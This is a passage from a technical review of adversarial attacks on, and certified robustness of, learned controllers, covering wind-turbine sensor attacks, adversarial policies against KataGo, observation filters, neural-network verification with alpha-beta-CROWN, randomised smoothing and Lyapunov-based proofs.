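An attack can be too strong for the controller to learn from. If false observations make it impossible to cross a narrow bridge, the controller fails every time and receives no signal about how to improve. The same attack may be harmless on open ground. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) therefore adjusts the strength of the attack to the situation.

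Their rule sets how much reward must remain achievable under attack. Suppose that from some state, the best possible controller could earn 100 without an attack and 20 under the worst one. With α = 0.6, the attack must leave at least 20 + 0.6 × 80 = 68 achievable. Nobody knows the best possible controller, so they use a slowly updated copy of the current one, and a network that estimates the copy's future reward at each attack strength. The program finds the largest strength that leaves enough reward achievable, then draws the actual strength at random, usually below that limit.

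Schott and colleagues tested adversarial training on HalfCheetah, a simulated robot, using observation attacks. Controllers trained at one fixed attack budget were robust mainly at that budget and did poorly at much smaller or larger ones. Training on randomly chosen budgets gave broader protection. The adaptive method with α = 0.6 did better than random budgets at every attack strength tested, and with no attack. The evidence covers only this robot, with three training runs per setting. Schott and colleagues also define the method for disturbances but have not tested it on them.

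### False readings at a wind farm

In *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control*, Quick, Nilsen and colleagues (2026) applied observation training to a simulated pair of wind turbines, one behind the other. Turning the front turbine slightly away from the wind steers its wake past the rear one, which can raise their combined power. The attacker could falsify readings of wind speed, wind direction, turbine angle and power, up to a limit for each sensor. It could change each error by at most a tenth of that limit every ten seconds, so the errors drifted as real ones often do.

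One wind-turbine study compared three ways of training a controller and an attacker against each other. In an "arms race", each new controller trained only against the latest attacker. In the second method, each new controller trained against all earlier attackers, and in the third, the controller and attacker learned at the same time. Even in its worst case, the best arms-race controller produced 7.9 percent more power than turbines that simply face the wind. A controller trained on random sensor noise lost 39 percent in its worst case.

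Training against only the latest attacker also made controllers lose abilities they had already learned. One version could no longer work with accurate sensors, and another could no longer cope with ordinary noise. Later versions sometimes relearned what earlier ones had lost, so a developer has to choose a good version from the series.

Several things make the 7.9 percent less impressive. Quick and colleagues selected that controller from many and tested it in five wind conditions against a few selected attackers. During the arms race, attackers usually beat the controllers they had trained against, so a new attacker trained against this controller might well do more harm. The wind always blew at 6 to 7 metres per second from within 3 degrees of west, while the attacker could falsify these readings by 4 metres per second and 10 degrees. The controller may therefore have learned mostly to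 ignore its wind sensors, which would work poorly in changeable weather. Quick and colleagues warn that another training run would almost certainly give different results.

They also tested a conventional controller whose design limited what false readings could affect. In the worst case, it lost its whole advantage over turbines that face the wind, but no attack could make it perform much worse than them.

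### Filtering the observations instead

Some defences leave the controller unchanged and filter its observations. *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) compared such filters in 192 combinations of controller, attack and defence on two simulated tasks, landing a spacecraft and driving on a motorway. It scored each combination by its reward across several attack budgets, as a fraction of the reward without an attack or a filter.

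The most useful filter on the landing task was a moving average of the last three observations, which raised the score of a SAC controller under PGD from 0.590 to 0.752. On the motorway, where PGD had not harmed the SAC controller, the same filter lowered the score from 1.004 to 0.530. Averaging makes a controller react to old information. In the disturbance game, a controller with a gain of 1 removes a deviation in a single step. If it acts on the average of its last three observations, the deviation swings across zero, and the swings shrink by only about 11 percent per step.

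Filters meant to detect suspicious observations harmed performance far more. Under a fast gradient sign method attack, a DQN lander scored 0.793 without a filter and −2.018 with an attack detector. Mohan and colleagues rightly conclude that defences should be tested both with and without an attack.

The attacks were probably too weak to rank the filters reliably. The program computes each perturbation against the controller alone and applies the filter afterwards, so no attack adapts to the defence. The one-step attack also harmed the DQN lander more than PGD did, which is a common sign of a poor search. One motorway controller scored exactly 1.000 under every attack and filter, which suggests it barely uses its observations. The benchmark does not yet include adversarially trained controllers.

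### A new attacker after every repair

The congestion study tested a repaired controller on the attack that had prompted the repair. Research on the board game Go gives the clearest evidence of what happens when someone trains a new attacker instead. The attacker is an opponent limited to legal moves. Those moves change the real board, so training against them is closer to disturbance training than to observation training.

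Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest Go program with public code. They could query its network but did not use its weights. Their first attacker won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo playing without look-ahead search, by tricking it into passing too early, which ended the game. They blocked this with a rule that forbade KataGo from passing when a pass could still affect the result. A newly trained attacker then lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and captured the whole ring. This attacker won all 1,048 games against the repaired program without search, and still won 95.7 percent when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, a setting far above human strength. Amateurs can beat both attackers, which win only by exploiting KataGo's mistakes.

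KataGo's developers added ring positions to its training. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports that the new version never lost to the original ring attacker. Further training, which used 8 percent as much computing as the defence, raised that attacker's win rate to 92 percent with only a slight variation of its original strategy. Training a separate attacker revealed an unrelated weakness, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones.

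Tseng and colleagues then ran nine rounds of training, each with a new attacker and a new defence. With a moderate amount of search, each defended program usually beat all the attackers it had trained against. To test the final program fairly, they trained another attacker that had seen none of the intermediate versions. This attacker, which also used a ring, won 81 percent of games when the program searched 512 positions per move. Training it took less than 5 percent of the computation used to train the program.

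The nine rounds of adversarial training gave some protection. The same attacker won only 4 percent of games when the program searched 4,096 positions, although the last attacker from those rounds still won 42 percent when the program searched 65,536. Replacing KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer did not remove the weakness either.

Go should be an easy case, since the attacker has few options and a human beginner can learn to defend against the ring. Controllers of physical systems face a wider range of attacks, though a limit on the size of the attacks may rule out the worst ones. Tseng and colleagues needed little computation to train a defence against any one fixed attack. Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computation as training the defences, so Tseng and colleagues suggest looking for faster attack methods that could supply many more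 examples.

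## Can the search for counterexamples end in a proof?

In the Go experiments, each repair failed once someone trained a new attacker. A proof would prevent this, because it also covers permitted attacks that nobody has tried. Two kinds of guarantee, first developed for image classifiers, now have versions for controllers. One calculates limits on what a network can output, and the other adds random noise to the input and bases its guarantee on probabilities.

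### Limits on a network's output

To prove that a classifier is robust on one image, a verifier must show that the correct class outscores every other class on every image within the perturbation budget. Let F be the correct class's score minus another class's score. The exact minimum of F over these images is usually too hard to calculate, but a lower bound above zero for each other class is enough for a proof.

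The crudest bounds come from tracking the range of each quantity separately. Take the tiny network

F(x) = ReLU(x) − 0.5x + 0.2, for x between −1 and 1

where ReLU(x) is zero for negative x and equal to x otherwise. The first term is at least 0 and the second at least −0.5, so F is at least −0.3. This proves nothing, although the true minimum is 0.2. The bound is too low because the two terms cannot reach their minimums together: the second does so only at x = 1, where the first is 1.

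Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain how the program alpha-beta-CROWN gets better bounds. It encloses each unit of the network between two straight lines. For a unit whose input lies between a negative number l and a positive number u,

αx ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ u(x − l) / (u − l)

for any α between 0 and 1. In the example, α = 0.5 gives F ≥ 0.5x − 0.5x + 0.2 = 0.2, the exact minimum. With α = 0 the bound is −0.3 again, so the choice of slope matters. In a deep network the program starts at the output and works backwards, replacing each unit with one of its two lines, until it has a linear function of the input that never exceeds F. The minimum of a linear function over a box is easy to calculate, and the whole pass takes about as long as computing a gradient.

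If the bound is not above zero, the program splits the box and bounds F on each part, a method called branch and bound. Splitting the example's box at zero gives the exact minimum without having to choose α, because ReLU(x) is a straight line on each side. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of parts at once.

The program usually begins with PGD, since there is no point in trying to prove a claim that a quick search can refute. If PGD finds no counterexample, the program tries a single bound on the whole box and then branch and bound. It reports "verified", "falsified" or, if time runs out, "unknown".

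Splitting the inputs takes much more computation as their number grows. Halving every side of a box makes 16 parts for the cart and pole's four inputs, 4,096 for a system with 12 inputs, and 2³⁰⁷² for a CIFAR-10 image. For large networks, the program therefore usually splits on whether internal units are active. For control systems with few state variables, it splits the inputs, as Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*.

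### Guarantees from random noise

Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common answer. Cohen and colleagues worked out in 2019 how much robustness this guarantees. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ in every pixel value, and the network labels a noisy copy correctly with probability p. An attacker who changes the image by an L2 distance B moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by B. The old and new clouds overlap, which limits how far p can fall. In the worst case, a flat boundary separates right answers from wrong ones and the attacker moves the image straight towards it. The probability of a correct label is then

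Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The correct class keeps its majority as long as B is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, that distance is 0.58, slightly more than the common CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5.

Smoothing works for networks of any size because it only requires running them. However, the guarantee applies to the majority vote and not to the original network, and the original network must be able to classify noisy images. A tester can only estimate p from a sample, so the guarantee holds with a stated level of confidence rather than certainty.

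### A function that falls at every step

Both guarantees concern a single decision. A verifier could extend the first one to a controller by calculating a box that contains every possible next state, then a box for the step after that, and so on. But each box is larger than necessary and the next calculation starts from it, so the excess can build up over a long run.

A Lyapunov function provides a guarantee without requiring a long run, unlike the Lyapunov exponent, which is an average rate. It assigns each state x a number V(x), similar to the energy of a pendulum with friction. V is zero at the target state and positive everywhere else. If every step of the closed loop lowers V from every state in a suitable region except the target, all trajectories that start in that region approach the target. V is one kind of certificate, a function whose verified properties prove that no failure exists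 in a stated set.

This suits gradient search because the condition concerns one step from each state. To look for a counterexample, a tester maximises

V(f(x)) − V(x)

where f(x) is the next state. The gradient passes through the controller and the physics only once, so it cannot explode as it can over a long trajectory.

Take the system

xₜ₊₁ = 0.5xₜ + xₜ³

with V = x². In one step V changes by

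(0.5x + x³)² − x² = x²[(0.5 + x²)² − 1]

which is negative for any nonzero x of size below √0.5, or 0.707. A search on the range from −1 to 1 can find x = 1, where the next state is 1.5 and V rises by 1.25, from 1 to 2.25. The condition therefore fails on that range, and the certified region has to shrink to states of size below 0.707. No other choice of V could enlarge it, because a system that starts at 0.707 stays there and one that starts further out moves away.

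Even this search can miss the violation. Gradient steps that start within 0.517 of zero lead to x = 0, where V does not change, and only those that start further out lead to 1 or −1. A single random start therefore misses the violation 52 percent of the time, while ten independent starts all miss it about 0.14 percent of the time. The target, x = 0, is also a problem for verifiers, because no bound can show that V strictly decreases where it stays the same, so most verifiers exclude a small area around the target.

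The certified region also needs to be one that trajectories cannot leave. Even if V falls everywhere in a box, a trajectory may leave the box and reach states where V rises. Researchers therefore usually certify the set of states where V is below some threshold ρ. A trajectory cannot leave that set, because V would have to rise first.

A counterexample here, a state from which V rises, may show only that V was a poor choice, whereas an adversarial example is an actual error by the classifier. The loop described earlier, which alternately multiplies a deviation x by 2 and by 0.4, converges even though V = x² quadruples at every doubling. A better choice is V = 5x² just before a doubling and V = x² just after it. Starting from x = 1, this V falls from 5 to 4 and then to 3.2.

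### Learner, search and verifier

For most systems nobody knows a suitable V, so researchers train a network to represent it, usually together with the controller. The usual procedure is a loop:

1. A learner adjusts the controller and V to reduce violations of the condition at a stored set of states.
2. A search looks for new states that violate the condition.
3. If the search finds any, they join the stored set and the learner runs again.
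4. If it finds none, a verifier tries to prove the condition for the whole region.

This is a min-max problem like adversarial training, with states in place of images. Adversarial training covers the area around each training image, whereas this loop has to cover a whole region of states.

Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020), in *Neural Lyapunov Control*, used one program, the logic solver dReal, for both search and proof. The solver either proves that no violation exists or returns a state that violates a very slightly relaxed version of the condition. Some of these states satisfy the original condition, but they do no harm as extra training data. Chang and colleagues applied the loop to four systems with two to six state variables. The solver took 2 percent of the learning time for a pendulum and 8 percent for a two-link balancing robot. The certified regions were 300 to 600 percent larger than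 those of a standard linear design.

These proofs had weaknesses. For the two larger systems, Chang and colleagues slightly relaxed the conditions after training because dReal ran into numerical problems. Later work found that their method did not ensure that the controller holds the system still at the target. If it does not, a proof that the system converges to the target is wrong. The solver would not have revealed this mistake, because it skips a small ball around the target.

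A logic solver also returns few counterexamples at a time. *Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Neural Networks* (2020) notes that a learner can overfit to one or two new states, so the next counterexamples are close by. To counter this, its method adds more points near each counterexample.

Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, replaced the solver with PGD during training. PGD produces large batches of counterexamples quickly on a graphics processor, and alpha-beta-CROWN has to check the result only after training. They also relaxed the condition. Earlier methods required V to fall throughout a box and then certified the largest set {V < ρ} that fitted inside. Yang and colleagues required that, for each state in the box, either V is at least ρ, or V falls by a fixed fraction and the next state stays in the box. V no longer has to fall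 at states outside the certified region. For a planar quadrotor, a drone that moves in a vertical plane, PGD always found violations of the old condition, so the earlier approach could not have produced a proof.

They applied the method to controllers that do not observe the full state, including one for a quadrotor with six lidar rays. A second network estimates the state from the readings, and the proof covers the true state and the estimation error together. They also found that the verification code for an earlier method, applied to a simulated aircraft, had skipped parts of the box. After they corrected the code, the earlier training method no longer worked on that system.

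Training with PGD removes violations at individual states, but the resulting networks may still be hard to verify because their calculated bounds are loose. Shi and colleagues therefore divided the box into parts, trained the networks to lower the calculated upper bound on the violation in each, and split the parts that remained unproven. They kept a PGD term in the loss because it removes most counterexamples quickly. After training, the verifier started from the parts already created. The table compares verification times for the two methods.

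| System | State variables in the proof | Yang and colleagues | Shi and colleagues | Increase in certified volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 33 seconds | 1.8 seconds | 2.1 times |
| Pendulum, angle reading only | 4 | 94 seconds | 5.3 seconds | 2.0 times |
| Quadrotor | 6 | 1.1 hours | 49 seconds | 16 times |
| Quadrotor with lidar | 8 | 8.9 hours | 0.8 hours | 164 times |

The verifier examined about 2.7 billion parts in the last proof. Without the parts from training, it had not finished after 12 hours. Comparing volumes in many dimensions can exaggerate the difference in size between regions. In eight dimensions, a region that is 1.9 times as wide in each dimension as another of the same shape has 164 times the volume. The larger region fills only about 0.1 percent of the box that Shi and colleagues examined.

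### From two state variables to twelve

Training loops that start from counterexamples need a controller that already almost works. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) adds a first stage that looks for such a controller. This stage trains on states from inside and outside the current estimate of the safe region, and widens the training box to cover simulated trajectories that reach the target. Random sampling would rarely hit the safe region, which for the cart and pole filled less than 1 percent of the final box. Counterexample training alone never produced a controller that passed any of the paper's tests on the cart and pole or the quadrotor.

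They worked in continuous time, where V must fall at every instant instead of at every step. The verifier then has to bound the product of V's gradient and the system's velocity, and linear bounds on products tend to be loose. It still took only 3 to 4 seconds on systems with two state variables, while dReal took between 2 minutes and 11 hours. On the cart and pole, the verifier took 21 hours and dReal returned no answer. The discrete-time proof by Shi and colleagues for the same task took 2.7 seconds but covered a region hundreds of times smaller.

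The evidence weakened as the systems grew. For three systems with six state variables, Li and colleagues found no violation with a strong PGD search but could not prove the full condition. For one of these, a quadrotor, they proved in 58 hours that trajectories cannot leave a certain region, but not that they reach the target. For a three-dimensional quadrotor with 12 state variables, longer PGD searches with more restarts often still found violations after prolonged training. Yet more than a million simulated trajectories from the estimated region all converged. Either V is wrong in places or a few rare trajectories fail, and neither test shows which.

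As an alternative to the loop, *PolarNet* (2026) describes a method that repeatedly estimates the controller's safe region and trains on states in and around it, without searching for counterexamples.

### Proofs that allow for disturbances

A basic Lyapunov proof assumes that nothing disturbs the system. Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026), in *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, extended the approach to disturbances and to errors in the model. Their condition, robust dissipativity, lets V rise, but only by as much as the disturbance pays for. Let d be the disturbance at one step and e the deviation that the designer wants to limit. At every step,

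V(next state) − V(state) ≤ γ²‖d‖² − ‖e‖²

Adding this up over a run cancels the intermediate values of V and, since V is never negative, leaves

Σ‖e‖² ≤ γ² Σ‖d‖² + V(first state)

The total squared deviation is therefore at most γ² times the total squared disturbance, plus an allowance for the starting state. H-infinity control also limits the ratio of these two totals. A second condition requires the state to stay in the certified region under every permitted disturbance. Both conditions must hold for every model error the designer allows for.

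During training, PGD searches jointly over the state, the disturbance and the model error for the combination that violates the conditions most, and a buffer stores the worst cases for later training steps. Junnarkar and colleagues also train on random samples, but these alone can miss violations confined to a thin layer. When PGD finds no violations for several rounds in a row, the program simulates trajectories from a larger box and expands the region if they converge. After training, the program searches for the largest threshold ρ that alpha-beta-CROWN can verify, and PGD screens each candidate first to save verification time.

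They tested the method on a pendulum whose motor is barely strong enough to hold it horizontal. The table gives the certified area in terms of the pendulum's angle and speed. The first method replaces the sine function and the motor's limit with quadratic bounds, which turns the problem into matrix inequalities that a computer solves in about two seconds.

| Method | Certified area | Relative to matrix inequalities | Total time (minutes) |
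|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix inequalities | 0.16 | 1 | 0.03 |
| alpha-beta-CROWN, before training | 8.2 | 51 | 9 |
| After training V only | 10.8 | 67.5 | 36 |
| After training V and the controller | 12.5 | 78.1 | 32 |

Most of the 78-fold gain came from the verifier, which analysed the actual sine function and motor limit. For the original controller and V, it certified 51 times the area that the matrix inequalities had, and adversarial training enlarged that area by a further 52 percent. In a second experiment, the torque reaching the pendulum could differ from the controller's command by up to 25 percent. There the verifier certified 10.2 times the area that the matrix inequalities had, and training enlarged it by 35 percent.

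The performance guarantee in the first experiment is loose. With γ = 100 and a constant disturbance at the permitted limit of 0.075, it allows a combined root mean square of 7.5 for angle and speed, although a pendulum hanging straight down is only 3.14 radians from upright. The proof that the state never leaves the certified region is probably more useful.

The experiment also indicates how far PGD can be trusted on a small system. After training, PGD found no violation in an area of 13.1, and the verifier proved that 12.5 of this contained none. PGD could have missed violations in the remaining 5 percent, or the verifier's bounds could be too loose there.

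### Guaranteed reward under false observations

A Lyapunov function needs equations for the system and a target state, and an Atari game has neither. Guarantees for such tasks instead concern the total reward when an attacker alters the observations.

An early method, CARRL, bounds the controller's Q-values over every possible true state, then chooses the action with the best guaranteed value. But the Q-values come from a network and may be wrong, so a bound on them does not bound the actual reward. Another approach is to prove that the attack cannot change any action during the run. Kumar, Levine and Feizi point out in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2021) that this proof fails if a single action can change, even at a harmless moment.

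Another approach is to use randomised smoothing, adding Gaussian noise to every observation and bounding the total reward directly. The proof for classifiers does not carry over, because it requires the attack to move the cloud of noisy inputs without changing its shape. In a run, the noise at the first step affects the controller's action and therefore what the attacker sees next. Suppose the attacker alters the second observation only if the first noise value was positive. Half of the cloud then moves and the other half stays, so the result is no longer a shifted Gaussian.

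Kumar and colleagues repaired the proof in two stages. They first showed that an attacker gains nothing by acting at random. They then showed that, for the purpose of the bound, no attacker who reacts to earlier noise is worse than one who spends the whole budget on a single number in the first observation. That attack does shift the cloud without changing its shape, so the classifier formula applies again. If the smoothed controller reaches a given total reward with probability p, then under attack it does so with probability at least

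Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

where B is now the square root of the sum of the squared changes over the whole run. With p = 0.99 and B equal to σ, the guaranteed probability is 0.91. The formula cannot be improved without knowing more about the task, because Kumar and colleagues constructed a case that reaches the bound exactly.

In Pong and on the cart and pole, the smoothed controllers were guaranteed a higher average reward under any attack than undefended ones achieved under one practical attack. The method treats the task and the controller as a black box, so it also works with images.

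The guarantee is weak against an attack that persists. An error of L2 size 0.05 in each of 500 observations gives B = 0.05 × √500, or about 1.12. With σ = 0.2, a probability that is 0.99 without the attack then has a guaranteed minimum below 0.001. The attacks that did so much damage to walking robots persist in this way, with a fixed budget at every step. More noise would strengthen the guarantee but make the controller worse at its task.

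An average can hide occasional disasters. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, therefore bound a measure that penalises variation in the total reward R:

(1/β) log E[exp(βR)], with β below zero

For small β this is roughly the mean plus β/2 times the variance. With β = −0.2, a controller that always earns 10 scores 10, while one that earns 5 or 15 with equal probability scores 7.8. To bound the measure, they calculate its worst value over all distributions of runs within a certain statistical distance of the unattacked one. They derive that distance by assuming that the attacker alters only the first observation, so the derivation covers less than their general description of the attack suggests. Kumar and colleagues had proved that this case is the worst, but only for their own bound.

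Li and colleagues also found that training with some risk aversion generally raised the guaranteed score, especially for larger attack budgets, even when they measured the score by the ordinary average. Too much risk aversion lowered it again. A machine-maintenance task shows why. A cautious controller repairs the machine at an earlier stage of wear, so a slightly wrong reading of a badly worn machine is less likely to delay the repair. An overcautious controller makes repairs that the machine does not need.

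### Dimension, cameras and the model of the system

The largest system with a full Lyapunov proof in these experiments has eight state variables, including estimation errors. Shi and colleagues suggest that splitting on the network's internal units instead of on states, as verifiers of image classifiers do, could extend the proofs to larger systems, but they have not tried it for controllers.

Camera images are harder to verify than lidar readings. A one-step proof has to cover every observation that each state could produce. A short formula can calculate the six lidar distances from the drone's height and angle. For a camera, the verifier would need a mathematical model of how the scene, lighting and lens produce each image, and would have to calculate bounds through that model. Yang and colleagues left images to future work. Smoothing can handle images, but it guarantees only a level of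 reward, and only if the test runs resemble actual use.

A Lyapunov proof also holds only for the equations the verifier receives. In the pendulum experiments of Junnarkar and colleagues, these equations are a simple approximation of the motion, Euler's method with steps of 0.01 seconds, so the proof strictly concerns that approximation. For some systems, nobody has good equations. In *Neural Lyapunov Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability Guarantees* (2022), Zhou, De Sterck and colleagues trained one network to predict the system's motion and another to provide the controller and V, then checked V with a logic solver.

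A known limit on the model's error can become part of the proof, at a price. Suppose the real system is

xₜ₊₁ = 0.5xₜ + xₜ³ + wₜ

where w is an unknown error of size at most 0.05. For V = x² to fall whatever w is, 0.5|x| − |x|³ must exceed 0.05, which holds only for x of size between about 0.10 and 0.65. The certified region shrinks from 0.707 to 0.65, and the proof guarantees only that the system ends up within about 0.10 of the target. The limit of 0.05 itself has to come from measurements of the real system, and no verifier can check it.
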